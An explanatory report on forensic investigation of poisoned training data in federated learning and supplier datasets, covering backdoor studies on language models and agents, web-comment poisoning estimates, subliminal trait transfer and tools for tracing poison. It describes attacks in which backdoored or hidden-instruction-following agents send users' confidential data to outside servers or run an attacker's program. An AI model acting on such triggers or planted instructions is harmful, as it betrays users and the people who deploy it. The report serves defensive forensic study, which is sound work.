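# Investigating poisoned training data from federated learning and third-party suppliers: missing tools and guidance

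## What does it mean to investigate training data that came from others?

Machine-learning models learn their behaviour from examples, which the model's developer often did not collect. Some examples come from a supplier who sold them, labelled them or put them on the web. Others stay on the phones or in the hospitals where they arose, and the developer receives only the results of training on them. Investigating such data means tracing a model's misbehaviour back to the examples that caused it, and to the people or organisations behind them. This work is part of AI forensics. *AI Forensics Across White-, Grey-, and Black-Box Access* (Dehghantanha and Homayoun, 2026) describes the field as investigation after an incident, by someone who rarely has access to the whole system and whose findings must withstand an outside challenge.

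Suppose twelve hospitals train one model to find pneumonia in chest X-rays without sharing their scans. The model seems to work well until a radiologist notices that it labels every scan with a small bright rectangle in the lower left corner as healthy, however sick the patient is. Or suppose a company buys 200,000 customer messages, already labelled "fraud" or "genuine", and trains a filter on them. The filter catches most fraud but lets through every message that contains a certain harmless-looking phrase.

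Either failure could be the result of an attack or an accident. One hospital's portable scanner might stamp that rectangle on scans from routine check-ups, nearly all of them of healthy people, and the labellers might have thought the phrase meant that a customer was verified. The company can at least search its dataset for the phrase, though it may not know who labelled the messages. The hospital network knows who its twelve members are, but it has never seen any of their scans.

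### Poisoning, targets and triggers

Data poisoning means deliberately adding or altering training data so that the trained model behaves as the attacker wants. According to the US standards institute NIST (2025), the first known case was a 2006 attack on software that generated signatures for computer worms. An untargeted attack makes the model worse overall, which ordinary performance figures usually reveal. A targeted attack changes the model's output only on inputs the attacker chose, without affecting general accuracy. Researchers measure targeted attacks by their attack success rate, the share of those inputs on which the model gives the output the attacker wanted.

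A backdoor is hidden behaviour that a model shows only when its input contains a chosen pattern, called the trigger. In BadNets, the first such attack on image classifiers, researchers in 2017 pasted a small patch onto some training images and changed their labels to a single class. The trained classifier then assigned any picture with the patch to that class. NIST treats backdoors and targeted attacks as separate categories. *Tracing Back the Malicious Clients in Poisoning Attacks to Federated Learning* (Jia, Fang and colleagues, 2024) instead classes a backdoor as a targeted attack in which any input with the trigger is a target. This usage suits an investigator better, because both kinds of investigation start with a wrong answer from a model that otherwise seems sound.

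In a clean-label attack, the attacker poisons examples without controlling their labels. Someone else assigns the labels in good faith, so a buyer who rechecked all of them would find nothing wrong. According to NIST, a clean-label backdoor typically needs more poisoned examples than one in which the attacker also controls the labels.

In model poisoning, an attacker tampers with the model directly rather than through its training data. In federated learning, the arrangement in the hospital case, a participant can send a manipulated model update instead of, or as well as, training on manipulated data. Guidance that the Australian Cyber Security Centre (2025) issued with agencies from seven other countries uses the term more loosely, for any malicious change to a model.

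Few documented attacks have occurred outside the laboratory. NIST lists Microsoft's chatbot Tay in 2016, mass mailings meant to mislead Gmail's spam filter, and doctored ransomware samples sent to the malware-scanning service VirusTotal. All of these systems kept learning from data that strangers sent them. The Australian Cyber Security Centre says that attackers are already poisoning training data and that several organisations have been victims, but it doesn't name them. Most knowledge about tracing poisoned data therefore comes from experiments in which researchers poisoned the data themselves.

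### One round of federated learning

Federated learning trains one shared model on data that stays with many participants, called clients. McMahan, Moore and colleagues (2016), in *Communication-Efficient Learning of Deep Networks from Decentralized Data*, coined the term at Google with mobile phones in mind. A typical round has five steps, as Avent, Kairouz and colleagues (2019), in *Advances and Open Problems in Federated Learning*, lay them out:

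1. The server picks some of the clients that are eligible at the moment. A phone, for instance, may have to be idle, charging and on wi-fi.
2. Those clients download the current shared model and a training program.
3. Each client trains the model on its own data and arrives at a slightly different model. The difference from the model it downloaded is its model update.
4. The server combines the updates. It may drop slow clients, and it may use secure aggregation, a cryptographic method that shows it only the sum of many updates and never a single one.
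5. The server applies the combined update to the shared model.

The usual way of combining is federated averaging, which weights each client by the size of its dataset. If client k holds nₖ examples out of n in total and trains its copy of the model to wₖ, the new shared model is

w(new) = (n₁/n)·w₁ + (n₂/n)·w₂ + … + (n_K/n)·w_K

where K is the number of clients taking part. The weights add up to one, so it comes to the same thing to start from the old model and add the weighted updates, gₖ = wₖ − w(old).

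Real models have many parameters, but one is enough to show the arithmetic. Suppose hospital A has 600 scans, B has 300 and C has 100, and the shared parameter starts at 2.0. Local training moves it to 2.1 at A, 2.2 at B and 1.5 at C, so the updates are +0.1, +0.2 and −0.5. Weighted by each hospital's share of the scans (0.6, 0.3 and 0.1), they change the shared parameter by 0.06 + 0.06 − 0.05 = 0.07, to 2.07. Now suppose C multiplies its update by ten before sending it, which Jia and colleagues describe as part of a common backdoor attack. C's weighted contribution becomes −0.5 and the shared parameter drops to 1.62, even though C has only a tenth of the data and the other two hospitals' updates were both positive.

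If the server kept all three updates, an investigator can see which one was out of line, but if it kept only the total, −0.38, the investigator cannot tell whether one client produced it or all three did. McMahan and colleagues, who proposed the original design, saw no reason to store updates after applying them. They also pointed out that the server can average updates without knowing who sent them, so clients could even send theirs through an anonymising network such as Tor. They presented this as a privacy advantage, but it deprives an investigator of the main evidence.

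### Many phones or a few hospitals

How much an investigator can find out depends on who the clients are. In cross-device learning, they are phones or other small devices. Google's Gboard keyboard and Apple's recogniser for "Hey Siri" are early examples. Avent and colleagues put the typical population at between a million and ten billion devices, with 50 to 5,000 taking part in any one round and each likely to take part only once in training a given model. The server has no identifiers for looking up individual clients.

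In cross-silo learning the clients are organisations, typically between 2 and 100 of them, each with a fixed identity and able to join every round. Here there is somebody to telephone. Kuo, Yadav and Smith (2025), in *Research in Collaborative Learning Does Not Serve Cross-Silo Federated Learning in Practice*, interviewed 21 people who work on such projects, many of them in health care and finance, and found that adoption remains limited. Their subjects worried about trust between the parties, legal requirements and incentives far more than about communication costs, on which much of the research concentrates. Legal contracts and a central coordinator are among the remedies for distrust that the study lists. (Some organisations also divide the data by feature, as when a bank and a shop hold different facts about the same customers. They exchange intermediate results during training, and the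 averaging formula above does not apply.)

For both kinds of client, the data differs from one client to another, which the papers call "non-iid". Avent and colleagues distinguish several ways it can differ. A label may be more common for some clients than for others, as kangaroos are in Australia or in zoos. The inputs may differ even though the labelling rule is the same, as when people write the same words in different handwriting. The same label may cover things that look different from place to place, such as parked cars with and without snow. People may also give the same input different labels, and some clients have much more data than others.

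This unevenness makes honest clients look like attackers to an investigator. Jia and colleagues calculate an influence score for each client, which estimates how far that client pushed the model towards a given output. Attackers score high, but so do honest clients who happen to hold many examples of the label the attacker wanted. A clinic that mostly examines healthy people will push a pneumonia model towards "healthy" much as an attacker would. In the arithmetic above, C's update pointed the wrong way even before C tampered with it.

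Experiments reproduce this condition only roughly. Most standard benchmark datasets come from outside federated learning, and researchers split them among artificial clients, sometimes with only two labels each. Nguyen, Bettinelli and colleagues (2026), in *From Data Heterogeneity to Convergence*, warn that MNIST, a widely used collection of handwritten digits, can overstate how well a method will do on harder images. A tracing method that works on MNIST may therefore do worse on more difficult data.

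### Data from suppliers

Third-party data is data that someone outside the organisation sold, licensed, produced to order or offered for download. The difficulty here is nearly the reverse, because the developer has every example but did not see any of them being created. *FALC* (Staeves, Jaisinghani and colleagues, 2026), a catalogue of the forensic traces that AI systems leave behind, describes the ways of acquiring data and what remains of each.

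When a developer buys data from a broker, there are records of negotiations, payments and access, and perhaps notes from whoever inspected the data. Records of commissioned work are more scattered. Crowd workers or a labelling firm may label the developer's own material, or specialists may write answers for a model to imitate, and the contractor may hold the calls for participation, the labelling software and its logs. A public dataset is free, so there may be no invoice and no supplier obliged to explain the data to whoever downloads it.

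Web crawls gather pages from people who have no dealings with the developer. The *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence (TrojAI) Final Report* (2026), from a US government research programme on hidden behaviour in models, rates poisoning of such web-scale collections as theoretically feasible and increasingly practical. If another model generated the text, the investigator may also have to examine that model and its prompts. Staeves and colleagues judge that tracing data alterations introduced through generated text requires new techniques.

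Developers often combine these kinds of data in one training set. *AI Data Security* (2025), written by the US National Security Agency with US and foreign partner agencies, points out that inaccurate third-party material, whether malicious or unintentional, can compromise the models trained on it and any later models that build on those.

### Four tasks, and how they differ from prevention

Investigators have to notice the misbehaviour, trace it to data, identify who is responsible and repair the model. People tend to treat these as one task, and research covers some of them much more than others.

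Tracing studies mostly assume that someone has already noticed the problem. Jia and colleagues start from a misclassified input that someone has already recognised as the attacker's target. A user might report it, or an automatic detector might flag it. In the hospital case, detection depended entirely on one radiologist noticing the rectangles.

Tracing means finding which examples, supplier or client caused the misbehaviour. NIST calls this poison forensics, a form of root cause analysis. It depends on records saved from training. *Beware What You Autocomplete* (2026), a paper on backdoors in code-completion models, observes that methods for federated learning typically assume the server stored gradient information, which model updates are made from, during training. Jia and colleagues reduce the storage needed by saving the shared model and the clients' updates only for some rounds, which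 they call check points. Tracing should also allow for the possibility that there was no attack. Dehghantanha and Homayoun want every investigation to include the null hypothesis that a faithfully working model did harm without one, and they treat influence estimates as indicators, not automatic proof of cause.

A successful trace is not enough to identify who is responsible. The client behind a harmful update may be a fake that the attacker injected, or a genuine hospital whose systems the attacker has taken over. A supplier may have passed on in good faith data that a subcontractor spoiled. Staeves and colleagues hold that investigators can rarely tell from a model's behaviour alone whether somebody introduced a property on purpose. They consider established forensic techniques good enough to find out where a dataset came from and how the developer got it. They think investigators would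 have to adapt existing methods to establish what state the data was in on arrival, and would need new ones to determine its effect on the model. These are judgements, not measured results, but they are plausible because linking a particular record to a wrong answer is harder than following a paper trail.

Repair means removing the harmful influence, either by retraining without the suspect data or by unlearning, which changes a trained model so that it behaves as if it had never learned from certain data. Mistakes in the earlier tasks carry over into the repair. For example, if investigators trace the backdoor to the wrong hospital, they discard clean patient scans and leave the backdoor in place.

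Prevention aims to stop poisoning before it does damage, by vetting sources, cleaning datasets or filtering out unusual updates during training. The Australian Cyber Security Centre considers preventive measures often more effective than detection where data is concerned, which is plausible on cost. But defenders have to judge every example or update without knowing what the attack will look like. In experiments by Jia and colleagues, defences applied during training had limited effect when client data was very uneven or malicious clients were numerous. A forensic investigator starts after the damage but, unlike those defenders, can work back from a specific wrong answer. Prevention and forensics therefore complement each other, and NIST presents them that way.

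### What the investigator holds

Dehghantanha and Homayoun argue that what an investigation can conclude depends more on access than on the type of system. In their invented example, a financial firm's AI assistant begins to steer clients towards a fraudulent product. The company that supplied the model holds the data used to adapt it and can link the behaviour to poisoned examples. The firm can use its logs and prompts to rule out some other explanations. The regulator can show little more than that the assistant behaves badly. Their central observation is that training data is the most durable evidence, and often the most informative about poisoning, but also often the hardest to obtain. They have not tested their scheme on a body of real investigations, though this observation hardly depends on such a test.

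Federated learning does not fit their scale well. The organisation running the server has the model's weights and training settings, which would normally count as full access, but it has none of the training data. The table lists what an investigator inside the developing organisation can expect to have, if the organisation kept it.

| | Own data | Third-party data | Federated learning, visible updates | Federated learning, hidden updates |
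|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Raw data** | All of it, before and after preparation | The delivered or downloaded copy; the supplier's originals and discarded items stay elsewhere | None; it stays with the clients | None; it stays with the clients |
| **Origin** | Internal collection records | Contracts, payments, download logs and any provenance (the record of where data came from, who handled it and what they changed) from the supplier; hashes and signatures can tie the copy to the published version | The names of institutions; for phones, often no lasting identity | At best a list of who took part in a round; for phones, often not even that |
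| **Individual contributions** | Every example, with its source if the metadata survives | Every example, but often not the person who wrote or labelled it | Each client's update in the stored rounds, though not the examples behind it | Only the sum of many updates |
| **Training record** | Settings, data order and saved versions of the model | The same for the developer's own training; little about how the supplier labelled or generated the data | Settings, shared models and client updates at check points; no view of training inside a client | Settings, shared models and summed updates; no view of training inside a client |

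## How can poisoned data enter through suppliers and participants?

A dataset that a company buys has usually passed through several hands. For example, customers and fraudsters wrote the 200,000 messages behind the fraud filter, a firm collected them, workers labelled them, a vendor packaged and sold them, and a hosting service stored the files. The buyer then cleaned them and mixed them with its own data. An attacker can change the data at any of these points, and what an investigator can find afterwards depends on where the change happened.

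| Point in the chain | What an attacker can change | What may remain as evidence |
|---|---|---|
| **Source** | The content itself, before anyone collects it | Older copies of a page, posting records, user accounts |
| **Collector** | What the collecting program sees, or which items it keeps | Crawl logs, raw pages, filter settings |
| **Labeller** | Labels, ratings and written answers | Worker accounts, time stamps, other workers' labels for the same item |
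| **Vendor** | Anything in the delivery, including the instructions given to a model that generated it | Contracts, earlier versions of the dataset, generation logs |
| **Host** | The file behind a link, after the dataset came out | Hashes of the original file, changes in who owns a web domain |
| **Buyer** | The mix of data, or the ready-made model that the buyer trains further | Internal logs, saved versions of data and model |

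### Planting text on the web

In 2023, Nicholas Carlini and colleagues argued that poisoning web-scale training datasets is practical, and they described two ways to do it. The first exploits datasets that are distributed as lists of web addresses, so that each user downloads the contents afresh. When a domain on the list expires, an attacker can buy it and change what users download. The second is to edit Wikipedia, which anyone can do. Carlini's team argued that an attacker could manipulate up to 6.5% of Wikipedia's tokens (the words and word fragments that language models process), according to *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (Souly, Rando and colleagues, 2025). Both methods leave decent evidence. Wikipedia keeps the history of its pages, and a file changed after a domain was resold will not match the original hash, if anyone recorded one.

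These attacks depend on knowing in advance which sources a developer will use. Graf, Hajishirzi and colleagues (2026), in *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda*, asked whether an attacker could manage without that knowledge, simply by posting comments all over the web. They sampled 181,857 pages from Common Crawl, a public web archive that supplies most of the text in open training datasets, and detected comment sections on 3.4% of them. They then replaced the comments in their copies with their own text. Some 71.9% of these survived the conversion of the page to plain text, and 5.5% of those got past the filters for format, language and quality. The chance that an attempted comment reaches the training data is therefore

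0.034 × 0.719 × 0.055 ≈ 0.0013

or about one in 750. To get 250 poisoned documents into the data, an attacker would have to try roughly 190,000 pages, which Graf and colleagues consider feasible with automated posting. They posted nothing on live websites, so their estimate leaves out spam protection that is invisible in a stored page, and they tested only one set of filters. The same method showed that advertisements are a dead end for the attacker, because their text doesn't appear in what the crawler extracts.

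An investigator would find planted comments scattered across sites whose owners were not involved. Graf and colleagues suggest comparing copies of a page from successive crawls to flag new comments. They have not tested this filter, but the same comparison could help date a poisoned comment afterwards.

### How many documents are enough?

The figure of 250 comes from Souly and colleagues, a team mainly from Anthropic, the UK AI Security Institute and the Alan Turing Institute. Earlier researchers had assumed that an attacker controls a fixed share of the training text, such as 0.1%. Larger models train on more text, so under that assumption an attacker needs more poisoned documents to target them. Souly and colleagues tested whether a fixed number of documents would be enough.

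They trained language models from scratch with 600 million, 2 billion, 7 billion and 13 billion parameters, on about 20 tokens of text per parameter. They inserted 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents at random places in the text. They also trained the two smaller sizes on half and on double the usual amount of text. Training each of the 24 combinations three times produced 72 models.

Each poisoned document began with up to 1,000 characters of ordinary text, followed by the trigger (the word SUDO in angle brackets) and 400 to 900 randomly chosen tokens. A model that learned the backdoor would write normally until the trigger appeared, then produce gibberish. To measure this, the team had the models continue 300 test passages with and without the trigger and compared the perplexity of the results, a measure of how unpredictable a text is. They took an increase of more than 50 as a sign that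 the backdoor had worked.

Inserting 100 poisoned documents was not enough to create the backdoor, but 250 were enough in models of every size, with an increase in perplexity of more than 200 by the end of training. The backdoor worked even in the largest models, which were trained on over 20 times as much clean text as the smallest. Poisoned documents averaged 1,680 tokens, so 250 of them totaled 420,000 tokens, or 0.00016% of the 13-billion-parameter model's training data.

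Souly and colleagues found a similar result in fine-tuning, the further training of an existing model on a smaller set of examples. They trained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct to comply with harmful requests when a trigger was present. For a given number of poisoned examples, increasing the clean examples from 1,000 to 100,000 made little difference to the attack success rate. Developers often get fine-tuning data from outside contractors, and the team points out that an attacker could infiltrate one, though there is less research on how feasible this is.

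The finding about 250 documents is not evidence that so few could make a commercial model do something dangerous. Souly and colleagues chose gibberish as the backdoor's output because they could measure it right after pretraining, the long first phase in which a model learns from raw text. They did not test whether the backdoor survives the later phases, in which developers teach a model to follow instructions and refuse harmful requests. In a related experiment, further training on clean text slowly weakened a backdoor that switched the model's output from English to German. Anthropic says the pattern may not hold for models above 13 billion parameters or for more harmful behaviour, such as writing insecure code, which earlier researchers had found harder to implant. The company also argues that an attacker's main difficulty is getting any particular document into the training data, not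 the number of documents needed, because someone who could guarantee the inclusion of one web page could always make it longer.

Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026) have since tried a more dangerous backdoor in *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*. They pretrained models of up to 4 billion parameters on 100 billion tokens of web text, then used only clean data to turn them into agents that carry out requests by running commands on a computer. The poison was meant to make the agent download and run a program from the attacker's web address. One trigger was any file path containing the word "anthropic", which a user might supply without any help from the attacker. With 0.1% of the text poisoned, the largest model produced the attacker's command at least once in 32 attempts for 92.7% of the test requests that contained this trigger. The figure was 10.5% when the trigger was a rare string of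 punctuation.

Hu and colleagues also tried the rare string with only 2,500 poisoned documents, compared with about half a million in the 0.1% condition. In a single training run, the finished agent produced the command for 1.4% of the prompts. The backdoor survived the later training, but it was far weaker than the one in the gibberish study, which used a tenth as many documents. The figure of 250 was measured for one simple behaviour, so an investigator shouldn't use it as a general minimum.

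The most effective poison in this study was ordinary prose. One document was a note on a software change that mentioned in passing that a certain path now triggers an installation step. A filter that looks for strange strings or chat transcripts would find little in such text. But the documents teach the model a fixed web address, so an investigator who has seen the agent run the command can search the training text for that address. The investigator should also save a copy of the downloaded program, because the attacker can replace the file at that address at any time.

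It is less clear whether larger models retain poisoning better. In the experiments by Hu and colleagues, the backdoor was stronger in larger models. Graf and colleagues trained smaller models, with 65 million to 1.3 billion parameters, on text that favoured one company over a rival, such as Boeing over Airbus. After clean fine-tuning, the smallest model kept about 40% of the bias, while the two largest kept less than 15%. The results may differ because the poisoning taught different behaviours. Ordinary fine-tuning gives a model many chances to unlearn a general preference, but hardly any to unlearn its response to a trigger that never appears in the fine-tuning data.

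### Three ways into an agent's training

*Malice in Agentland* (Boisvert, Puri and colleagues, 2025) examines the supply chain for agents that browse the web or use software tools. Developers fine-tune these agents on traces, which are step-by-step records of what an agent saw and did. The attacker wants the agent to send a user's confidential information to an outside server whenever a specific trigger appears. The paper compares attacks on the traces, on the ready-made model the developer starts from, and on the environment where the traces are recorded.

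An attacker who poses as a data supplier can include poisoned traces in the data they deliver. For a customer-service agent trained on about 4,000 traces, 40 poisoned traces had no effect, 80 gave an attack success rate of 1%, and 100 (2.5% of the traces) gave a rate of 97%. For a web-browsing agent trained on 45,000 recorded steps, 225 poisoned steps were the fewest that had any effect, and 454 (1%) raised the success rate to 99%. A small increase in poisoned data can therefore turn an attack that almost always fails into one that almost always succeeds, at least in this set-up.

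An attacker can also publish a model that already contains the backdoor. Boisvert and colleagues fine-tuned such models on thousands of clean examples, and the attack still succeeded more than 90% of the time in customer service tasks and every time in web tasks. An investigator who examined only the developer's own data would miss the poison, because it was in someone else's training set. A quarter or half of the starting models' training data was malicious, so a more lightly poisoned model might lose its backdoor sooner.

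The third attack, which the team calls environment poisoning, needs no access to the dataset or the model. Many developers have a stronger "teacher" model explore websites and tools, then train a cheaper model on the recorded traces. An attacker who controls a page or a tool can hide an instruction in it. If the teacher follows the instruction, an accurate trace of what it did goes into the training set. With 5% of customer-service traces poisoned, the attack succeeded every time. With 2.3% of web traces poisoned, it succeeded 92% of the time. The same hidden instruction worked on the cheaper model even without poisoned training, but only in 17% and 41% of cases.

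To test whether a developer could have screened the data first, Boisvert and colleagues ran both kinds of poisoned dataset through four guardrail models, which are language models built to flag harmful content. In each cell below, the first number is the percentage of poisoned examples the model flagged, and the second is the percentage of clean examples it flagged by mistake.

| Guardrail model | Supplied traces, web | Supplied traces, customer service | Poisoned environment, web | Poisoned environment, customer service |
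|---|---|---|---|---|
| Granite Guardian | 0.1 / 0.1 | 0.0 / 0.9 | 0.0 / 0.0 | 0.0 / 0.9 |
| AprielGuard | 3.2 / 0.6 | 4.3 / 6.3 | 69.3 / 0.0 | 9.7 / 6.5 |
| Qwen3Guard | 1.0 / 0.8 | 0.0 / 0.2 | 0.0 / 0.0 | 0.0 / 0.4 |
| GPT-OSS-Safeguard | 7.5 / 9.3 | 7.8 / 51.8 | 6.6 / 6.0 | 20.8 / 50.3 |

Among the guardrail models, only AprielGuard comes close to being useful, and only on the web data from a poisoned environment. The supplied traces contained little that such a model could recognise. The trigger resembled an ordinary accessibility label or a privacy notice with a reference number, and the harmful step was a tool call, which agents make routinely. Whether a call is wrong depends on what the user asked for, but the guardrail models judged steps mostly in isolation. GPT-OSS-Safeguard flagged half of the clean customer-service examples because they contained addresses and card numbers.

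Traces from a poisoned environment do contain an explicit instruction to misbehave, which probably explains AprielGuard's one success. The instruction seems to have worked on some of the other guardrail models as well, since they flagged even less than before. AprielGuard would still have let through more than 370 of the 1,242 poisoned web examples. Boisvert and colleagues consider that enough for an attack, because 225 had some effect in their experiment with supplied traces. However, they are inferring from one attack to another, and removing the flagged examples might considerably weaken the backdoor.

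Testing the finished agent on its normal work would not have helped either. Agents trained on poisoned traces did their tasks about as well as agents trained on clean ones, and better than the untrained model, so a buyer would have been satisfied. Detection is easier for an investigator than for the guardrail models, though, because after an incident the investigator may know which server received the stolen information and can search the traces for it. A search for near-duplicates in a supplier's web data could also turn up pairs, because the team made each poisoned example by copying a clean one and adding a hidden element.

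### Traits that pass through generated data

Poisoned data that another model generated may contain nothing an investigator could search for. In 2025 Cloud and colleagues described subliminal learning, in which a model picks up a trait from data that has no apparent connection with that trait. *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (Nief, Fu and colleagues, 2026) describes the experiment. Researchers instruct a teacher model to love cats and have it continue lists of three-digit numbers. They discard every answer that contains anything else, then fine-tune a student, which is the same model without the instruction, on the remaining numbers. The student is then more likely to say cats when they ask for its favourite animal.

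Nief and colleagues repeated this and found the effect fragile. It depended on LoRA, a kind of fine-tuning that takes little compute because it leaves the original model unchanged and trains a small addition to it. The effect was strongest when the addition was medium-sized, and it disappeared when they trained the whole model. It also faded or disappeared when the student's opening instructions in the test differed from those in training.

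Other researchers have found the effect in more than lists of numbers. In *You Didn't Have to Say It like That* (Gisler, He and Qiu, 2026), a teacher model with a preference for a certain animal paraphrased unrelated sentences, and the student's preference for that animal rose by up to 19 percentage points. Strict checks that the paraphrases were faithful did not prevent this. *Defence against the dark arts of distillation* (2026) reports subliminal learning in eight further tasks and a method for identifying and preventing it.

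A supplier may be able to do this on purpose without knowing which model the buyer will train. In the original experiments the trait hardly passed between unrelated models, but in *Phantom Transfer*, Draganov, Dur and colleagues (2026) found a way to pass a preference between them. They told a teacher model to feel warmly about a target, such as the United Kingdom or Ronald Reagan, while giving short answers to everyday requests. They then removed every answer that matched one of about 100 patterns for the target or in which another model detected any warmth towards it. The remaining data looked like a dataset for teaching brevity. Students from other model families still acquired the preference, though unevenly. For Reagan the attack success rate was 96% in Qwen3-14B, 74% in Llama-3.1-8B and 6% in Gemma-4-12B, compared with zero after training on clean data.

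None of the eleven defences that the team applied to the data stopped the attack consistently. One had another model rewrite every answer. Another used a classifier trained on known poisoned examples, which sorted data into five groups with about 30% accuracy, compared with 20% for guessing. Investigators would therefore struggle to identify the poisoned examples this way. Methods that score training examples by their influence on the model do not reliably filter out subliminal learning either, according to *Can Data Attribution Filter Out Subliminal Learning?* (2026). Audits of the finished model sometimes detected a problem, but they did worse when the preference appeared only with a trigger.

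In most of these experiments, every example in the dataset came from the biased teacher. When Draganov and colleagues mixed in clean data, the outcome depended on the share of poisoned examples rather than their number, and 2,000 among 5,000 worked as well as 4,000 among 10,000. Souly and colleagues found the reverse for backdoors with a trigger. A supplier who provides a small part of a fine-tuning set could therefore plant a trigger more easily than a general bias. An investigator looking into this kind of bias would want to know which model generated the data and what instructions it had, and normally only the vendor can provide that information.

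### Compromised and fake clients

In federated learning, an attacker can alter a client's data, take over its training program or join as a fake client. All three can look the same from the server. Someone who can alter the records in a hospital's archive needs no access to the training program, which works correctly but computes a harmful update from the bad data. The altered records stay in the archive, where the hospital could find them. An attacker who takes over the program can send any update they like, and the hospital may search its archive without finding anything wrong. A fake client has no real patients or users behind it, so investigators would need to examine the record of how it joined.

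*How To Backdoor Federated Learning* (2018), an early paper on such attacks, showed that attacking the software is much more effective than poisoning the data alone. A malicious participant trains a model that does both the normal task and the attacker's, and crafts its update so that this model replaces the shared one. In one experiment, 80,000 participants trained a model to predict the next word of a text. Eight malicious participants were enough for 50% accuracy on the attacker's chosen sentences, compared with 400 when they only poisoned data. Triggers for this kind of model can look harmless. *BackFed* (2025), a set of standard tests for such backdoors, includes a trigger that makes the model complete "pasta from Astoria tastes" with "delicious".

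Shejwalkar, Houmansadr and colleagues (2021) argued in *Back to the Drawing Board* that most research on poisoning federated learning assumes far too many malicious clients. Some attacks require control of a quarter of all clients, which would mean 250 million phones for Google's Gboard keyboard, with its roughly one billion installations. An attacker would have to buy phones at about $25 each or infect other people's, escape detection and keep up with changes to the app. Anyone able to do this could make money more directly by stealing passwords. Shejwalkar and colleagues think an attacker could realistically control at most 0.1% of clients for data poisoning and 0.01% for model poisoning.

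Within those limits, and with plain averaging, data poisoning lowered the shared model's accuracy by at most two percentage points on three benchmark datasets. Model poisoning lowered it by up to ten points on FEMNIST, a collection of handwritten characters. Simple defences prevented most of the damage. One scales down any update above a fixed size, which would have reduced the effect of hospital C's tenfold update in the earlier example.

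But Shejwalkar and colleagues studied only untargeted attacks, which make a model worse overall, and their limits don't rule out the 2018 backdoor. Model poisoning, the attack through the software, needs eight participants in 80,000. That is 0.01%, the most they consider realistic for this kind of attack. Data poisoning needs 400 participants, or 0.5%, which is five times the limit they set for it. They also assume that the operator can keep out fake accounts, so their limits don't apply where it can't.

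Percentages mean little when a network has only a few clients, because one hospital in twelve is already 8% of the network. Shejwalkar and colleagues found untargeted data poisoning completely ineffective in such networks. They also consider model poisoning unlikely, because banks and hospitals sign contracts and have professionals to maintain their software. This argument depends on how careful these institutions are, which the researchers did not measure, and hospitals do get hacked.

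Researchers have not settled how serious backdoors are in practice. Some asked in a paper's title whether you can really backdoor federated learning, and others replied in theirs that you can. *SoK* (2025), a benchmark of federated poisoning attacks and defences, lists both papers. Defences applied during training do not settle the question either, because Jia and colleagues found limits to them.

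### Confirmed incidents

Few real attacks are publicly documented. NIST lists three cases (Tay, Gmail's spam filter and VirusTotal), and none involved a vendor, a labeller or a federated client. The Australian Cyber Security Centre mentions victims but doesn't name them or describe their cases. They may have reported in confidence, but nobody else can check how the data got in or whether it was poisoned.

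A short record is weak evidence that attacks are rare. The backdoored agents in the studies by Hu and colleagues and by Boisvert and colleagues did their normal work as well as clean ones, so a company with such an agent might never discover the backdoor. But the point about stealing passwords applies to suppliers too. Someone who breaks into a data vendor can often profit sooner from what is stored there than from a backdoor in a model that a customer may train next year.

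The 2026 breach at Mercor, a company that recruits specialists to produce training data for AI developers, exposed data the company held. This is not evidence of poisoning, because intruders can copy files without changing them. A customer of a breached vendor would want to know whether the intruders could also alter the datasets, and could compare later deliveries with copies or hashes from before the breach.

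## What does tracing poisoned data require when one organisation holds all of it?

An organisation that has every training example can trace a problem by removing some of the data, retraining the model and checking whether the misbehaviour is gone. Investigators have more to work with here than in any other setting, but the work can still be slow and the result misleading.

### Retraining without one supplier

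Suppose the company with the fraud filter bought its 200,000 messages from three suppliers: 100,000 from X, 60,000 from Y and 40,000 from Z. An analyst notices that fraud gets through when it contains the harmless-looking phrase, and collects 100 fraudulent messages with that phrase. The filter lets 97 of them pass. The company then runs a leave-one-source-out test: it trains three new filters, each without a different supplier's messages, and tries the same 100 messages on each. The table gives invented results for two situations.

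| Training data | Fraud passed if only Z's data is poisoned | Fraud passed if Y's and Z's data are both poisoned |
|---|---|---|
| X, Y and Z | 97 | 97 |
| Y and Z | 98 | 98 |
| X and Z | 96 | 96 |
| X and Y | 3 | 95 |
| X alone | 3 | 4 |
| Y alone | 2 | 97 |
| Z alone | 98 | 98 |

If only Z's data is poisoned, three training runs are enough, because the filter recovers when Z's messages are missing. But if Y and Z both bought messages from the same subcontractor, and each delivered enough poison to create the backdoor, it remains whichever supplier the company leaves out, so no supplier appears responsible. The company needs three more runs, each on a single supplier's data, to find that Y and Z can each create the backdoor alone.

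Testing every combination of suppliers soon becomes impractical. For k suppliers, there are 2ᵏ − 2 combinations that keep at least one and leave out at least one, which is 6 for three suppliers, 1,022 for ten and more than a million for twenty. Leaving out each supplier once and training on each alone takes only 2k runs, but it can miss poison spread over several deliveries. If three suppliers each deliver 150 poisoned messages and a backdoor needs 250, any two suppliers are enough to create it but none is enough alone. Training also involves chance, so a careful investigator would repeat each run. With three suppliers, training the original filter and the three leave-one-out filters five times each takes 20 runs.

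Clean data can also confuse the result. Clarke, Dubiński and colleagues (2026), in *Homeopathic Learning*, found that a small set of poisoned examples may fail to create a backdoor alone, yet create a reliable one when mixed with clean examples of the same task and format. The clean examples help the model learn that the bad behaviour goes with the trigger and not with the task in general. Training on Z's messages alone might therefore make Z look innocent. Leaving out X's clean messages might even stop the backdoor from forming in the filter and throw suspicion on X. If the backdoor disappears when a supplier's data is left out, that supplier is a suspect, but the company still has to find the poison in the data.

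A large language model costs much more to retrain than a fraud filter. *Scalable Influence and Fact Tracing for Large Language Model Pretraining* (Chang, Rajagopal and colleagues, 2024) rules out methods that need several training runs, because even one pretraining run is expensive. The company also can't test messages one at a time by retraining, because that would take 200,000 runs.

### Clustering and pruning

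Testing single examples would fail for another reason too. If the company removed one of 300 poisoned messages, the other 299 would probably keep the backdoor working. Shan, Bhagoji and colleagues (2022), in *Poison Forensics*, therefore designed their tool to search for groups. It was the first forensic tool for data poisoning in neural networks. The investigator gives it the model, all the training data, the details of the training process and one misclassified input with its wrong label. The tool then works in rounds:

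1. It calculates a gradient for each example, a list of numbers that shows in which direction the example would push the model's parameters. For this step it replaces the example's label with "no knowledge", meaning equal probability for every class, so that the gradient approximates the effect of forgetting the example.
2. It sorts the examples into two clusters with similar gradients.
3. It makes a copy of the model forget one cluster, by training the copy briefly to give the "no knowledge" answer for those examples and the usual answers for all others.
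4. It shows the copy the misclassified input. If the copy is at least as confident in the wrong label as the original model was, the forgotten cluster was innocent. The tool discards it and returns to step 2 with the rest.

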